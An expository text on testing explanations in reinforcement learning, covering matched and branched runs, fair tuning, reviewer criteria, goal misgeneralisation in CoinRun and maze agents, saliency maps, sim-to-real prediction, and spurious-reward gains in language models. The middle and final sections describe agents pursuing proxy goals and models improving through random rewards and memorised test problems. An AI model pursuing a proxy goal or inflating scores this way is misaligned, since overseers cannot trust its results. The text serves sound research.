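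Even then, the runs soon diverge. If one agent reaches the goal in 15 steps and the other takes 20, they begin their second episodes at different points in the environment's random number sequence. Reseeding the generator each episode from the run and episode numbers keeps the starting positions matched, but the agents will still be in different squares when the same random slip occurs, so they will learn different things from it.

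Learning can amplify a tiny initial difference. *Same Loss, Different Gradients* (2026) trained two copies of a network from the same weights on the same data. The copies computed their gradients in slightly different ways, so the gradients differed by about one part in a thousand, yet the weights were substantially different after 1,000 updates. In reinforcement learning, the copies would also start to collect different data. Networks with different weights can still score alike, so the researcher should estimate ρ from pilot pairs before counting on a saving. Pairing takes almost no extra effort, so it is worth doing even when the saving is small.

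### Branching one run into two

*Branching* restores the pairing partway through training. The experimenter copies a partly trained agent, changes one thing in one copy, and trains both for a short time, as Jordan and colleagues propose for large environments. A difference that appears soon afterwards probably comes from the change.

To restore a training run, the experimenter must recover the optimiser's running averages of past gradients, the state of the environment and the random-number generators, and any schedule that lowers the learning rate, along with the network's weights. For an agent like DQN, the experimenter must also recover its memory of past experience.

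*Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) used a strictly matched control. In one branch, it tripled the weight decay (a pull of the network's weights toward zero) for 200 steps. The control branch had the same optimiser state, seed and sequence of training batches. To check the set-up, the experimenters ran a control branch twice from each of three checkpoints and required the results to match bit for bit. They also checked that no branch shared computer memory with its checkpoint, because training a branch that did could have altered the checkpoint.

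Twenty branches from one parent provide less evidence than 20 independent experiments, because the change may help that parent and not others. Suppose the true effect varies between parents with a standard deviation of 1, and random events after the branch add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each comparison. Twenty comparisons from one parent then estimate the average effect across parents with a standard error of √(1 + 1/20), or 1.02. Two comparisons from each of ten parents reduce it to √(1/10 + 1/20), or 0.39. Training ten parents takes more compute, but a claim about an algorithm requires several.

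Branching also works badly for properties an agent must have from the start, such as network size. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) branched narrow and wide versions of an agent from parents with equal amounts of training, but notes that the parents could differ in competence and in the data they had collected.

### The citation reward in DR Tulu

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) used a branch to find out which reward had improved a language model that searches for sources and writes reports with citations. The main reward came from *rubrics*, question-specific lists of criteria that another model updated during training. The model also received a smaller reward for good citations. If the citation reward had caused the improvement, the paper would be wrong to attribute it to rubrics.

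They branched training at step 650, switched off the citation reward in one copy, and continued both to step 1,300.

| | HealthBench | ResearchQA | SQAv2 | DeepResearchBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With citation reward | 42.7 | 71.0 | 86.4 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Without | 44.7 | 71.9 | 86.7 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The model kept improving after step 650 without the citation reward. Shao and colleagues also conclude that the rubrics produced most of the improvement. But both copies had received the citation reward for the first 650 steps and may already have gained its benefit. The model averaged 53.9 before reinforcement learning began, and some of the rise to 61.2 came before the branch. A single branch at step 650 can't show whether the citation reward mattered earlier, but branching at step 0 as well would test that directly.

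The experiment also compared only one pair of runs, so nobody can say how much of the 0.6-point difference is chance. When Shao and colleagues had a different model answer the same HealthBench questions twice, its scores differed by 17.1 points, apparently on average per question. Across 900 questions, differences of that size would typically move the overall score by about 0.7 points even with no change in training. The citation reward could therefore have helped or hurt slightly. A more sensitive test would compare the accuracy of the citations, which the reward was meant to improve.

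The design was limited by computing time, since the final model took 27,000 GPU hours and Shao and colleagues state that testing every combination of the smaller rewards was beyond their budget. They have other evidence for the rubrics, because training with fixed rubrics instead of updated ones lowered the average score by up to two points.

### Equal tuning

To give every condition the same tuning effort, Patterson and colleagues suggest, as a minimum, testing the same number of settings for each method. If one method has a single hyperparameter tested at six values, a method with two hyperparameters could be tested at three values of one and two of the other, which also makes six combinations.

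The number of settings tried matters because the best-scoring setting is partly the luckiest. If all settings are equally good and each gets five runs, the best of ten will look about 0.7 standard deviations of a single run's score better than it is, and the best of 100 about 1.1. Scoring the chosen setting only on new runs with new seeds removes this bias. It doesn't correct for the chance that a better setting scored slightly lower in the first runs, so the result may understate what the method could achieve.

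Tuning only the new method can make a false explanation look true. For example, a researcher might add an exploration bonus to an agent and tune that agent's learning rate, but leave the ordinary agent's learning rate at its default.

| | Return | Visitation entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, default learning rate | 40 | 2.9 nats |
| No bonus, tuned learning rate | 70 | 3.8 nats |
| Bonus, tuned learning rate | 71 | 3.9 nats |

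Only the middle row shows that the bonus did almost nothing. The top and bottom rows alone seem to confirm that the bonus made visits more even and that more even visits raised the return. Measuring how even the visits were does not help, because the learning rate changed that too.

Real rankings can be just as fragile. In *CRAX*, three methods based on PPO scored between 25 and 34 on a task in which an agent pushes an object. Narrowing PPO's clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised all three to about 81, ahead of FOCOPS, a competing method. The clipping range is part of ordinary PPO, so it would have been wrong to attribute the original ranking to the methods' different approaches to safety.

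In *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) measure how much an algorithm's performance depends on tuning its hyperparameters for each environment. They first put the scores from each environment on a common scale. They define *sensitivity* as the average score when each environment gets its own best setting, minus the average score when all environments share the best single setting. Suppose setting 1 scores 1.0 and 0.4 in two environments, and setting 2 scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning separately gives an average of 0.9 and the best single setting, setting 1, gives 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.2.

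They used this to test a common explanation for why normalisation helps PPO: rescaling observations or value estimates supposedly makes the algorithm easier to tune, and so improves its performance. In over 4.3 million runs on simulated robots, the kinds of normalisation that raised PPO's tuned performance also raised its sensitivity. The others made little difference to performance. Easier tuning therefore does not explain the gains, at least on these robots and over the ranges of settings tested. Sensitivity needs to be read alongside performance, because a method that fails on every task with every setting has a sensitivity of zero.

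### Deciding on the analysis in advance

A *confirmatory* analysis tests a prediction that the researcher fixed before seeing the data. An *exploratory* analysis searches the data for patterns. Many good hypotheses come from exploration, but a researcher cannot test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it.

The danger is greatest with internal quantities because there are so many of them. A researcher might record value error, effective rank, dead units, gradient variance and several kinds of entropy, each at several points in training. If a component has no effect on any of 20 independent measures, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will differ significantly at the 5% level. A paper that reports only that one, with a plausible story about why it matters, looks just like a successful test of a mechanism. (Related measures tend to rise and fall together, which lowers the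 64% somewhat.)

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 measures, each must pass at the 0.25% level, and detecting a difference of half a standard deviation then takes about 120 runs per condition instead of 63. It usually takes fewer runs to explore with some of them, choose one measure, and test it on new runs.

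Researchers should also settle the number of runs beforehand. A researcher who checks after every ten runs, up to 50, and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false positive instead of 5%.

The way of summarising the runs should also suit what the experiment is testing. Many researchers now report the interquartile mean. With nine runs, as in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), this means dropping the two best and two worst and averaging the middle five. This makes the result less sensitive to a single unusual run, but can hide failures that matter. If eight of ten agents score 100 and two score 0, the mean is 80 and the interquartile mean is 100. If a component is supposed to prevent such failures, the interquartile mean could miss its entire effect. Patterson and colleagues consider the measure most useful across collections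 of environments, where very easy and nearly impossible games would otherwise dominate the average.

Researchers usually calculate a confidence interval for the interquartile mean by bootstrapping the runs. Burushkina and Thomas (2026) point out in *Confidence Intervals for the Interquartile Mean* that these intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true value as often as they should, and they derive intervals that do have this guarantee. The new intervals still describe only the middle half of the results, so the choice between the interquartile mean and the ordinary mean depends on the claim being made.

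### Judging a paper

The Reinforcement Learning Conference (RLC) asks its reviewers to judge whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. In one example from its instructions (RLC, 2025), a paper proposes a learning method meant to give neural networks richer features. The paper shows that the method scores higher but never measures the features. RLC tells reviewers to treat any claim about the features as unsupported, and lists such overclaiming among the major errors. The original case for C51 had the same gap between evidence and claim.

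The instructions also warn against tuning only the new method, using a baseline's default settings on an unfamiliar problem, and presenting a standard deviation as a confidence interval. They describe claims of "state of the art" performance, meaning the best yet achieved, as "rarely informative" and "rarely true".

RLC also lists criticisms that it considers overused and largely invalid:

- The paper tests too few environments, or the environments are too simple.
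- The method does not achieve state-of-the-art results.
- The method is too simple or only combines existing ideas.
- The paper has no theoretical justification.

These rules help keep reviewers from dismissing small controlled experiments, like those in the four-room maze, as toys. The first rule goes too far if readers apply it to every paper, as exploration bonuses on Atari show. Reviewers can fairly ask for more environments when a paper claims that a method works in general, but more environments would not test an explanation of what happens in one maze.

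Larger conferences have moved in the same direction in their written guidance. The 2026 reviewer guide from ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, states that a lack of state-of-the-art results is not by itself grounds for rejection, and that a paper can instead contribute by convincingly demonstrating new and relevant knowledge. In the guide's sample negative review, the reviewer criticizes a paper for too few runs and a possibly untuned DQN. The reviewer also objects that one experiment used the same step size for every method, which may simply have suited the new one. Neither conference's instructions show how reviewers behave in practice.

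A reader who wants to know whether a paper has explained its result can ask:

1. What is the claim, and which result would have counted against it?
2. Did the researchers measure the internal quantity that the claim names, in every condition?
3. How many separately trained agents lie behind each number, counting all branches of one parent as one?
4. Does the confidence interval rule out effects too small to matter or, for a claim of no effect, effects large enough to matter?
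5. Did the baseline get as much tuning as the new method, on the same problem?
6. Did the researchers choose the measure, the summary and the number of runs in advance, or else confirm the finding on new runs?
7. Does the claim extend to environments or training lengths that nobody tested?

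## Predicting behaviour when conditions change

Two agents can earn the same score for different reasons and then behave differently when their environment changes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an assistant that learns to book flights by looking for a scoring rule that reproduces its user's past choices. The user's real rule is −cost − 5 × stops − 3 for a night flight, but the assistant happens to learn cost − 5 × stops + 2 for a night flight.

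| Flight | User's real rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: cost 7, non-stop, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 3, non-stop, day | −3 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 9, non-stop, night | −12 | 11 |

Both rules lead to the non-stop flight in the past choice, so the record is consistent with either. In the new choice both flights are non-stop, and the assistant books the expensive night flight that the user likes least. Similarly, several goals in reinforcement learning can earn the same reward in training, and only a situation where those goals lead to different actions shows which one the agent acts on.

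### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test agents on levels they had never seen. A program generates the levels. The agent's character starts at the far left, has to get past obstacles and monsters, and earns its only reward by collecting a coin at the far right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new conditions but acts as if it had a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. "Goal" here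 describes a pattern of behaviour, and the agent need not represent a goal internally.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, which can look like partial success. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested a trained agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%.

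The remaining 3.63 points are too many to explain by luck with the levels. The coin may attract the agent slightly, or the trained agent may just survive longer than a program that runs into monsters. The better control is the same trained agent with an invisible coin. Shah and colleagues ran this control with ten seeds and found nearly identical rewards whether or not the agent could see the coin. In Langosco and colleagues' version, agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so a weak attraction is possible.

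If the agent runs past the coin, that rules out reaching the coin as its goal. At least two other goals remain possible, moving right and reaching a wall, because every training level ends at a wall on the far right.

| Change to the level | Agent seeks the coin | Agent moves right | Agent heads for the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, but the level is new | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin | Reaches the coin |
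| Coin moved | Collects it | Often runs past | Often runs past |
| Coin moved and invisible | Collects it much less often than a visible one | No difference | No difference |
| End wall made permeable | Depends on where the coin is | Goes through | Stops, or comes back |

Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, so the true rate of stopping is probably below 3% for agents like the ones tested.

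The *critic*, the part of a PPO agent that estimates values, produced much higher estimates near the end of the level, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. But the estimates peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, so a researcher who inferred the agent's goal from them would have predicted that it would stop there.

### Lost skill or wrong goal

A low score under new conditions can also mean that the agent no longer knows what to do. Shah and colleagues show this failure and a different one in the same agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know. During training, a partner visited them in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The agent got stuck when the researchers flipped its view upside down. When they replaced the partner with one that always took a wrong order, the agent moved through the obstacles as well as before,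 but it followed the partner into repeated penalties and scored lower than an agent that did nothing would have.

The difference is usually obvious on video, but Langosco and colleagues also give a way to calculate it. They compare how probable the agent's path is under two models. In one, the agent heads for a particular square with occasional random moves. In the other, it reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. On paths they constructed in a small grid, a path to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, and a wandering path had a probability of 0.07. They concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. A simpler check is to report a measure of skill, such as how often the agent dies, alongside which goal it reached.

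### How rare can the revealing levels be?

Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. Shah and colleagues found that scattering the coin over the last 20% of each training level was enough for agents to cope with coins anywhere.

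The 2% figure is surprising because an agent that runs right would get almost the same training score as a perfect agent. Suppose it collects every coin in ordinary levels and 59% of the moved ones. With 2% of coins moved, it would collect 99.2% overall.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain when a small difference in return might not be enough to steer training away from the wrong goal. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is suboptimal for the right one. Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and put returns on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average return is within α of the best. If training can stop at any policy within ε of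 the best, and α ≤ ε, it can stop at this one. The theorem shows only that this failure is possible.

They then varied α from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the corner. In another, it collected keys to open chests, and the wrong goal was to collect more keys than it needed. Fixing the behaviour in both games took about 10% of distinguishing levels. In the third game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough, so the 2% from CoinRun is not a general rule. Even the threshold for CoinRun is unknown, because Langosco and colleagues tried nothing between 0 and 2%.

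### Goals left over from earlier training

In these experiments, the researchers guessed which wrong goal an agent had learned and then built levels to reveal it. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use an agent's training history to predict what it would pursue. They trained PPO agents in small random mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one stage of training, and others had a second stage with a different object. They trained 298 agents in total, including versions with a distractor object in the maze.

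Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, over 100 episodes for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Training gave the agents no reason to behave consistently in these tests, but they did. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, so that the chance of reaching object A before object B depended only on the difference between their scores. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent reached first more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs.

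Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses had the strongest effect. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses of other colours more than for other red objects, while one trained on a red diamond mostly went for red objects. Early training also continued to affect choices after the target changed. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds.

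To explain this, they model an object's value as the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on an object g raises its value v until it reaches a ceiling, 1/τ, which they estimate at about 1.43. Meanwhile the value of any feature f changes by

(1/τ − v) · M(f, g) / M(g, g)

where M measures how strongly training on one thing carries over to another. M is 8.9 for crosses with themselves, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, with small overlaps between them. If all values start at zero and each stage runs until the ceiling, their estimates of M give these values:

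| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

An agent that already values red needs to learn little about crosses, because valuing red already brings it most of the way to maximum performance. The model therefore predicts that crosses will influence the agent less if they are introduced second, and Brown and Young observed this in agents whose two goals shared a feature.

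The most demanding test was to fit the model to agents trained in one stage and predict the behaviour of agents trained in two. The average error (a KL divergence, which is zero for perfect predictions) was 0.185. A version that used only the last goal had an error of 0.264, and assigning equal chances to every outcome gave 0.378. This is good evidence against the idea that an agent pursues only what it was last trained on. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version without it had an error of 0.202.

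In 87.71% of cases across the whole dataset, excluding near-ties, the model correctly picked which object the agent reached more often. The model was fitted to the same data, but its average error was hardly larger for training histories held out of the fit. When Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the accuracy was 79%. They trained only one agent per history, so nobody knows how much two agents with the same history would differ. They also used only one kind of network in one kind of maze.

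### Testing the stories behind saliency maps

Researchers often explain an agent's behaviour with a *saliency map*, a heat map of the screen showing which areas most influence the network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims that 11 papers had based on such maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

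Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations of this kind on agents they had trained. They used versions of Atari games that let an experimenter edit the game itself, for instance by moving an enemy. Most saliency methods instead blur or mask pixels, which can produce screens the game could never show.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A well-known explanation of how agents play is that they learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it, and the tunnel does light up on saliency maps. If it lights up because the agent is aiming at it, the bright patch should follow the tunnel when the bricks shift sideways. The patch faded when the bricks shifted left and grew stronger when they shifted right, and moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore it. The map therefore depends heavily on where the tunnel is. The experiment measured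 saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so it discredits the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels but does not show whether the agent does so.

The second test measured the agent's behaviour in Amidar, a maze game with enemies, where the score display was often as salient as the player's figure. Atrey and colleagues froze the displayed score, made it count down, reset it every few steps or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's rewards fell by different amounts, although the saliency of the score hardly changed. The agent therefore depended on the display, which an ordinary benchmark run would not have revealed. However, the saliency map did not show which changes would reduce its rewards most.

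The third explanation was that agents watch nearby enemies to avoid them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, saliency rose significantly as one of the five enemies came closer and fell significantly as another did. When the experimenters moved the enemies, both relationships disappeared, and the correlations for all five were between −0.06 and 0.04. Tracking only the first enemy during ordinary play would therefore have wrongly supported the explanation.

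### Unfamiliar states

An agent can also fail in a state it could have reached during training but seldom visited. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore divides test states into three kinds. *On-policy* states are those the agent visits when it follows its own policy. *Off-policy* states are ones it could reach but normally doesn't, and *unreachable* states could not have come up in training. In a maze, these might be a square on the agent's usual route, a square in a room it avoids, and a square beside a doorway that did not exist during training.

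The kind of state affects what a failure means. An experimenter can produce off-policy states by making the agent take a few random steps and then returning control to it. If an agent in a maze can't recover, it has probably learned a route rather than the maze's layout. Producing unreachable states usually takes a simulator with adjustable settings. A CoinRun level with the coin in the middle is unreachable because nothing an agent does in an ordinary level can move the coin.

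*Explore-Go* (2024) argues that training an agent in more of the reachable states also helps it in unreachable ones, because wider training exposes accidental patterns. If "down" happens to be the right move in every blue-background room the agent has visited, the agent may learn to go down whenever it sees blue. Such a coincidence is less likely to hold if the agent visits more rooms.

An example from Shah and colleagues supports this. Agents collected apples for reward in a grid with monsters, and could pick up shields to protect themselves. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them during training. When tested in 200-step episodes, they often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields they no longer needed, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had seen grids without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like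 agents trained in 200-step episodes.

### From simulation to real robots

Researchers who choose a robot policy by its score in simulation are predicting that higher-scoring policies will also do better on the real robot. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (2019) proposes checking this by measuring the same policies in both settings and computing the correlation between their scores. If the correlation is low, an improvement in simulation is a poor guide to whether the real robot will get better or worse, even if the robot performs well on average.

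Some recent simulators do well on this check. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 and a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real success at picking up objects, based on 752 real trials. The correlations for opening and closing things, which had fewer real trials, were positive but less certain. *X2Real* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for general manipulation tasks but 0.74 over all its tasks. Its comparison appears to test one policy across many tasks, so it shows which tasks are hard in reality, not which of several policies is best.

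A high correlation can also hide a wrong ranking, as *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns. Suppose four policies succeed in 10%, 60%, 62% and 64% of real trials, and in 5%, 58%, 55% and 52% of simulated ones. The correlation is 0.99 because the first policy does far worse than the others in both settings, but the rank correlation is only 0.2 because the simulation reverses the order of the other three. The mistake matters little here, since the policy that does best in simulation is only four percentage points below the best in real trials. The paper therefore also recommends a measure that weights each ranking error by the real difference in performance.

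Simulations predict real results better when they match the details of the real experiment. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared a general simulated benchmark with simulations that copied the real tasks, down to the number of training demonstrations, and found that the copies were more predictive. But a policy can get similar scores in simulation and reality while behaving differently. In *X2Real*, one policy put a spoon in a bowl in every real trial and in 80% of the simulated ones, but used different methods in the two settings. A change that interferes with only one of those methods could make the scores diverge.

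Choosing an algorithm is harder than choosing a finished policy, because the algorithm may have to keep learning on the robot, with little data and no easy way to start over. An algorithm that needs a billion simulated steps could rank first in simulation but be useless on the robot. Hamed, Naik, Bellinger and Mahmood examine this choice in *Rethinking the Suitability of RL Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Reinforcement Learning Journal, 2026).

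### A procedure for changing and predicting

The experiments on CoinRun and Amidar suggest a general procedure:

1. State what the agent is supposed to rely on, and name at least one rival.
2. Choose some changes that preserve that thing and others that remove it or set it against the rival.
3. Predict the result of each change under each explanation, before running anything. Include a measure of skill.
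4. Test several separately trained agents, with a control for success by accident.

Atrey and colleagues point out that a common mistake in the second step is to make what they call a *fat-hand* intervention, which also alters something else that matters. For example, moving the player to another part of the screen also changes its distance from every enemy. Mirroring the whole scene is often safer because it keeps the relations between objects the same.

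Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows why changing one thing is rarely enough to find out what an agent has learned. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. The agent might have ignored shape entirely, or used both and given colour more weight. Two further tests would help distinguish these possibilities.

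| Objects in the maze | Relies on colour only | Relies on both, mostly colour | Relies on shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line | Reaches it | Reaches it | Reaches it |
| Yellow gem and red line | Gem | Usually gem | Line |
| Red line alone | Finds it only by accident | Finds it more often than by accident | Reaches it |
| Yellow gem alone | Reaches it | Usually reaches it | Finds it only by accident |

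The first row keeps everything the same and tests whether the agent can still solve new mazes. An invisible object in the same place, as in CoinRun, controls for the agent reaching the object by accident. If a red line was the only object and the agent reached it no more often than an invisible one, the line's shape probably didn't influence the agent.

The same steps work for a claim about a method, such as Henaff and colleagues' explanation of why lifetime bonuses fail when the maps keep changing.

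### Changes that nobody thought of

Many benchmarks already test agents under new conditions by including levels they have never seen, but these levels vary only in the ways the designers built in. CoinRun's program, for example, could generate a practically endless supply of levels with different obstacles and monsters, but it always put the coin at the end. An agent could therefore have passed every held-out level while ignoring the coin. Once someone has found a revealing change, such as moving the coin, it is easy to add it to the benchmark and test every later agent on it.

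The change-and-predict procedure has the same weakness in another form, because the experimenter has to think of the rival explanation. A computer can do some of this work. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested training methods that find the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return and train on them more often. In the game with the cheese in the corner, these methods prevented the failure when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels, while ordinary training needed about 10%.

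The search depends on an accurate estimate of the best possible return. In the game with keys and chests, one of the methods did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate that return from experience. The search must also be able to reach the revealing levels. When such levels were absent from training, it could succeed only if it was free to edit ordinary levels into revealing ones. Someone still has to supply a reward that is correct in those unusual levels.

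Explanations can also fail to carry over to new conditions. Agents favoured colour over shape in Langosco and colleagues' maze but usually favoured shape in Brown and Young's. The two studies used different networks and objects, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. Training both networks on both sets of objects could show which. Until someone does this, neither "agents follow colour" nor "agents follow shape" is a safe prediction for a third set-up.

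## Testing explanations of reinforcement learning in language models

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming exercises. The model writes several answers to each problem, a program called a *verifier* gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely. If the model's score on a mathematics test then rises, the model may have learned to solve new kinds of problem, or it may be using an old ability more often, putting its answers where the marking program looks for them, or recalling test problems from its earlier training. The researcher may also have measured its starting score inaccurately.

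Many of the experiments below use GRPO, an algorithm that compares the answers in a group. Each answer's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO also clips changes in probability, as PPO does.

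### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the reward matters. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, and changed only the reward rule. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earns a reward | Gain on MATH-500, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
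| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The coin-flip reward is a negative control because it carries no information about which answers are right. A researcher who tested a new reward only on this model could have reported a 20-point gain even if the reward was no better than a coin flip.

Llama and OLMo models mostly did not improve or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Even for the Qwen model, the weaker rewards helped little on AIME 2025, a contest held after its training data ended. They changed its score by −0.4 to +4.5 points, and correct rewards clearly helped more.

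Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to what they call *code reasoning*. In 65% of its answers, the untrained Qwen model wrote Python code, which it could not run, and made up the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for answers without code, but only 28.0% fits the overall score.) Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this increase would have added about 10 percentage points to overall accuracy, roughly half the gain.

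They then tested the model's habit of reasoning in Python by changing it directly. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15.0 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's score by 19.4 points, because that model was more accurate without code. When they withheld the reward from answers that used Python, the gain from rewarding boxed answers disappeared. The gain from rewarding wrong answers remained on MATH-500 but shrank on harder tests. Code reasoning is therefore one cause of the improvement, but not the only one.

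### How could a coin flip strengthen a habit?

In June 2025 Shao and colleagues offered clipping as a hypothesis, and their revised paper of February 2026 presents it as the explanation. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.5 and the clipping limits are 20% either way. Random rewards push the probability up and down equally often. Above 0.6, clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones, so the probability tends to fall back. Below 0.4, it tends to rise again. But a token that starts at 0.9 has an upper limit of 1.08, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit affects it, and that pushes it up. Over many updates, tokens that were already likely become more likely.

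Code reasoning did not increase over 650 steps when clipping was switched off in any of three ways. However, unclipped runs with other seeds rose or fell by chance.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result with the same model and similar settings. Their runs often improved without clipping, and clipping sometimes made them worse. Clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that it contributed at least 17 times less to the updates than the unclipped part did. The two teams disagree on the direction of the effect, and both saw large differences between runs, so clipping is not an established explanation.

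Chen and colleagues propose instead that strong models benefit because random rewards do less damage when most answers are right. If n of 16 answers are right, their formula for the expected credit that right answers lose is n(16 − n)/16. That is all the credit those answers would have received from correct rewards, so random rewards give right answers no advantage over wrong ones on average, however strong the model is. The formula helps explain why scores fluctuate less in models that are nearly always right, but not why scores rise.

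### Weak starting scores

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning in language models, including *Spurious Rewards*. They compared the scores each paper reported for its models before reinforcement learning with the Qwen developers' official figures or with a standardised evaluation. Most of the papers had substantially under-reported these scores. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the properly tested untrained model.

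They suggest mundane causes, such as poor answer extraction, unsuitable sampling settings and too low a limit on answer length. The comparison is not always equal, because some official scores came from prompts with worked examples, while the papers used none. But adding examples to a prompt takes almost no effort, and a training method should at least beat it.

Changing the prompt alone can raise a model's score nearly as much as training it with random rewards. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao's team found that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 19.4 points over the default prompt.

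*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with the official chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's question. The template sharply lowered the untrained Qwen model's score, and much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored what the model could already do without the template. This could be compatible with the code-reasoning explanation if the template discourages the model from writing code. Comparing how many answers contain code with and without the template would test that.

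### Memorised test problems

Wu and colleagues also suspected that Qwen models had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

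The Qwen model had almost certainly seen many of the MATH-500 problems before. It completed half of them word for word, which is too many to be guesses, and it has no general ability to complete problems this way, since it scored zero on the newest tests.

To test whether memorised answers explained the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates new arithmetic problems. They trained the Qwen model on problems with five or ten steps. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable and improved little or not at all with random rewards, and collapsed when wrong answers were rewarded. They concluded that random rewards work by bringing out memorised answers.

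That conclusion goes too far, because the new problems are a different type from those in MATH-500, not just newer. Long sums with fractions and cubes may give the model fewer chances to use methods it already learned. A closer comparison would keep the MATH-500 problems and change their numbers. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in common test problems changed, which recall of stored answers cannot explain. But it stopped writing code when the same problem was told with a different story, so its method may depend on familiar wording.

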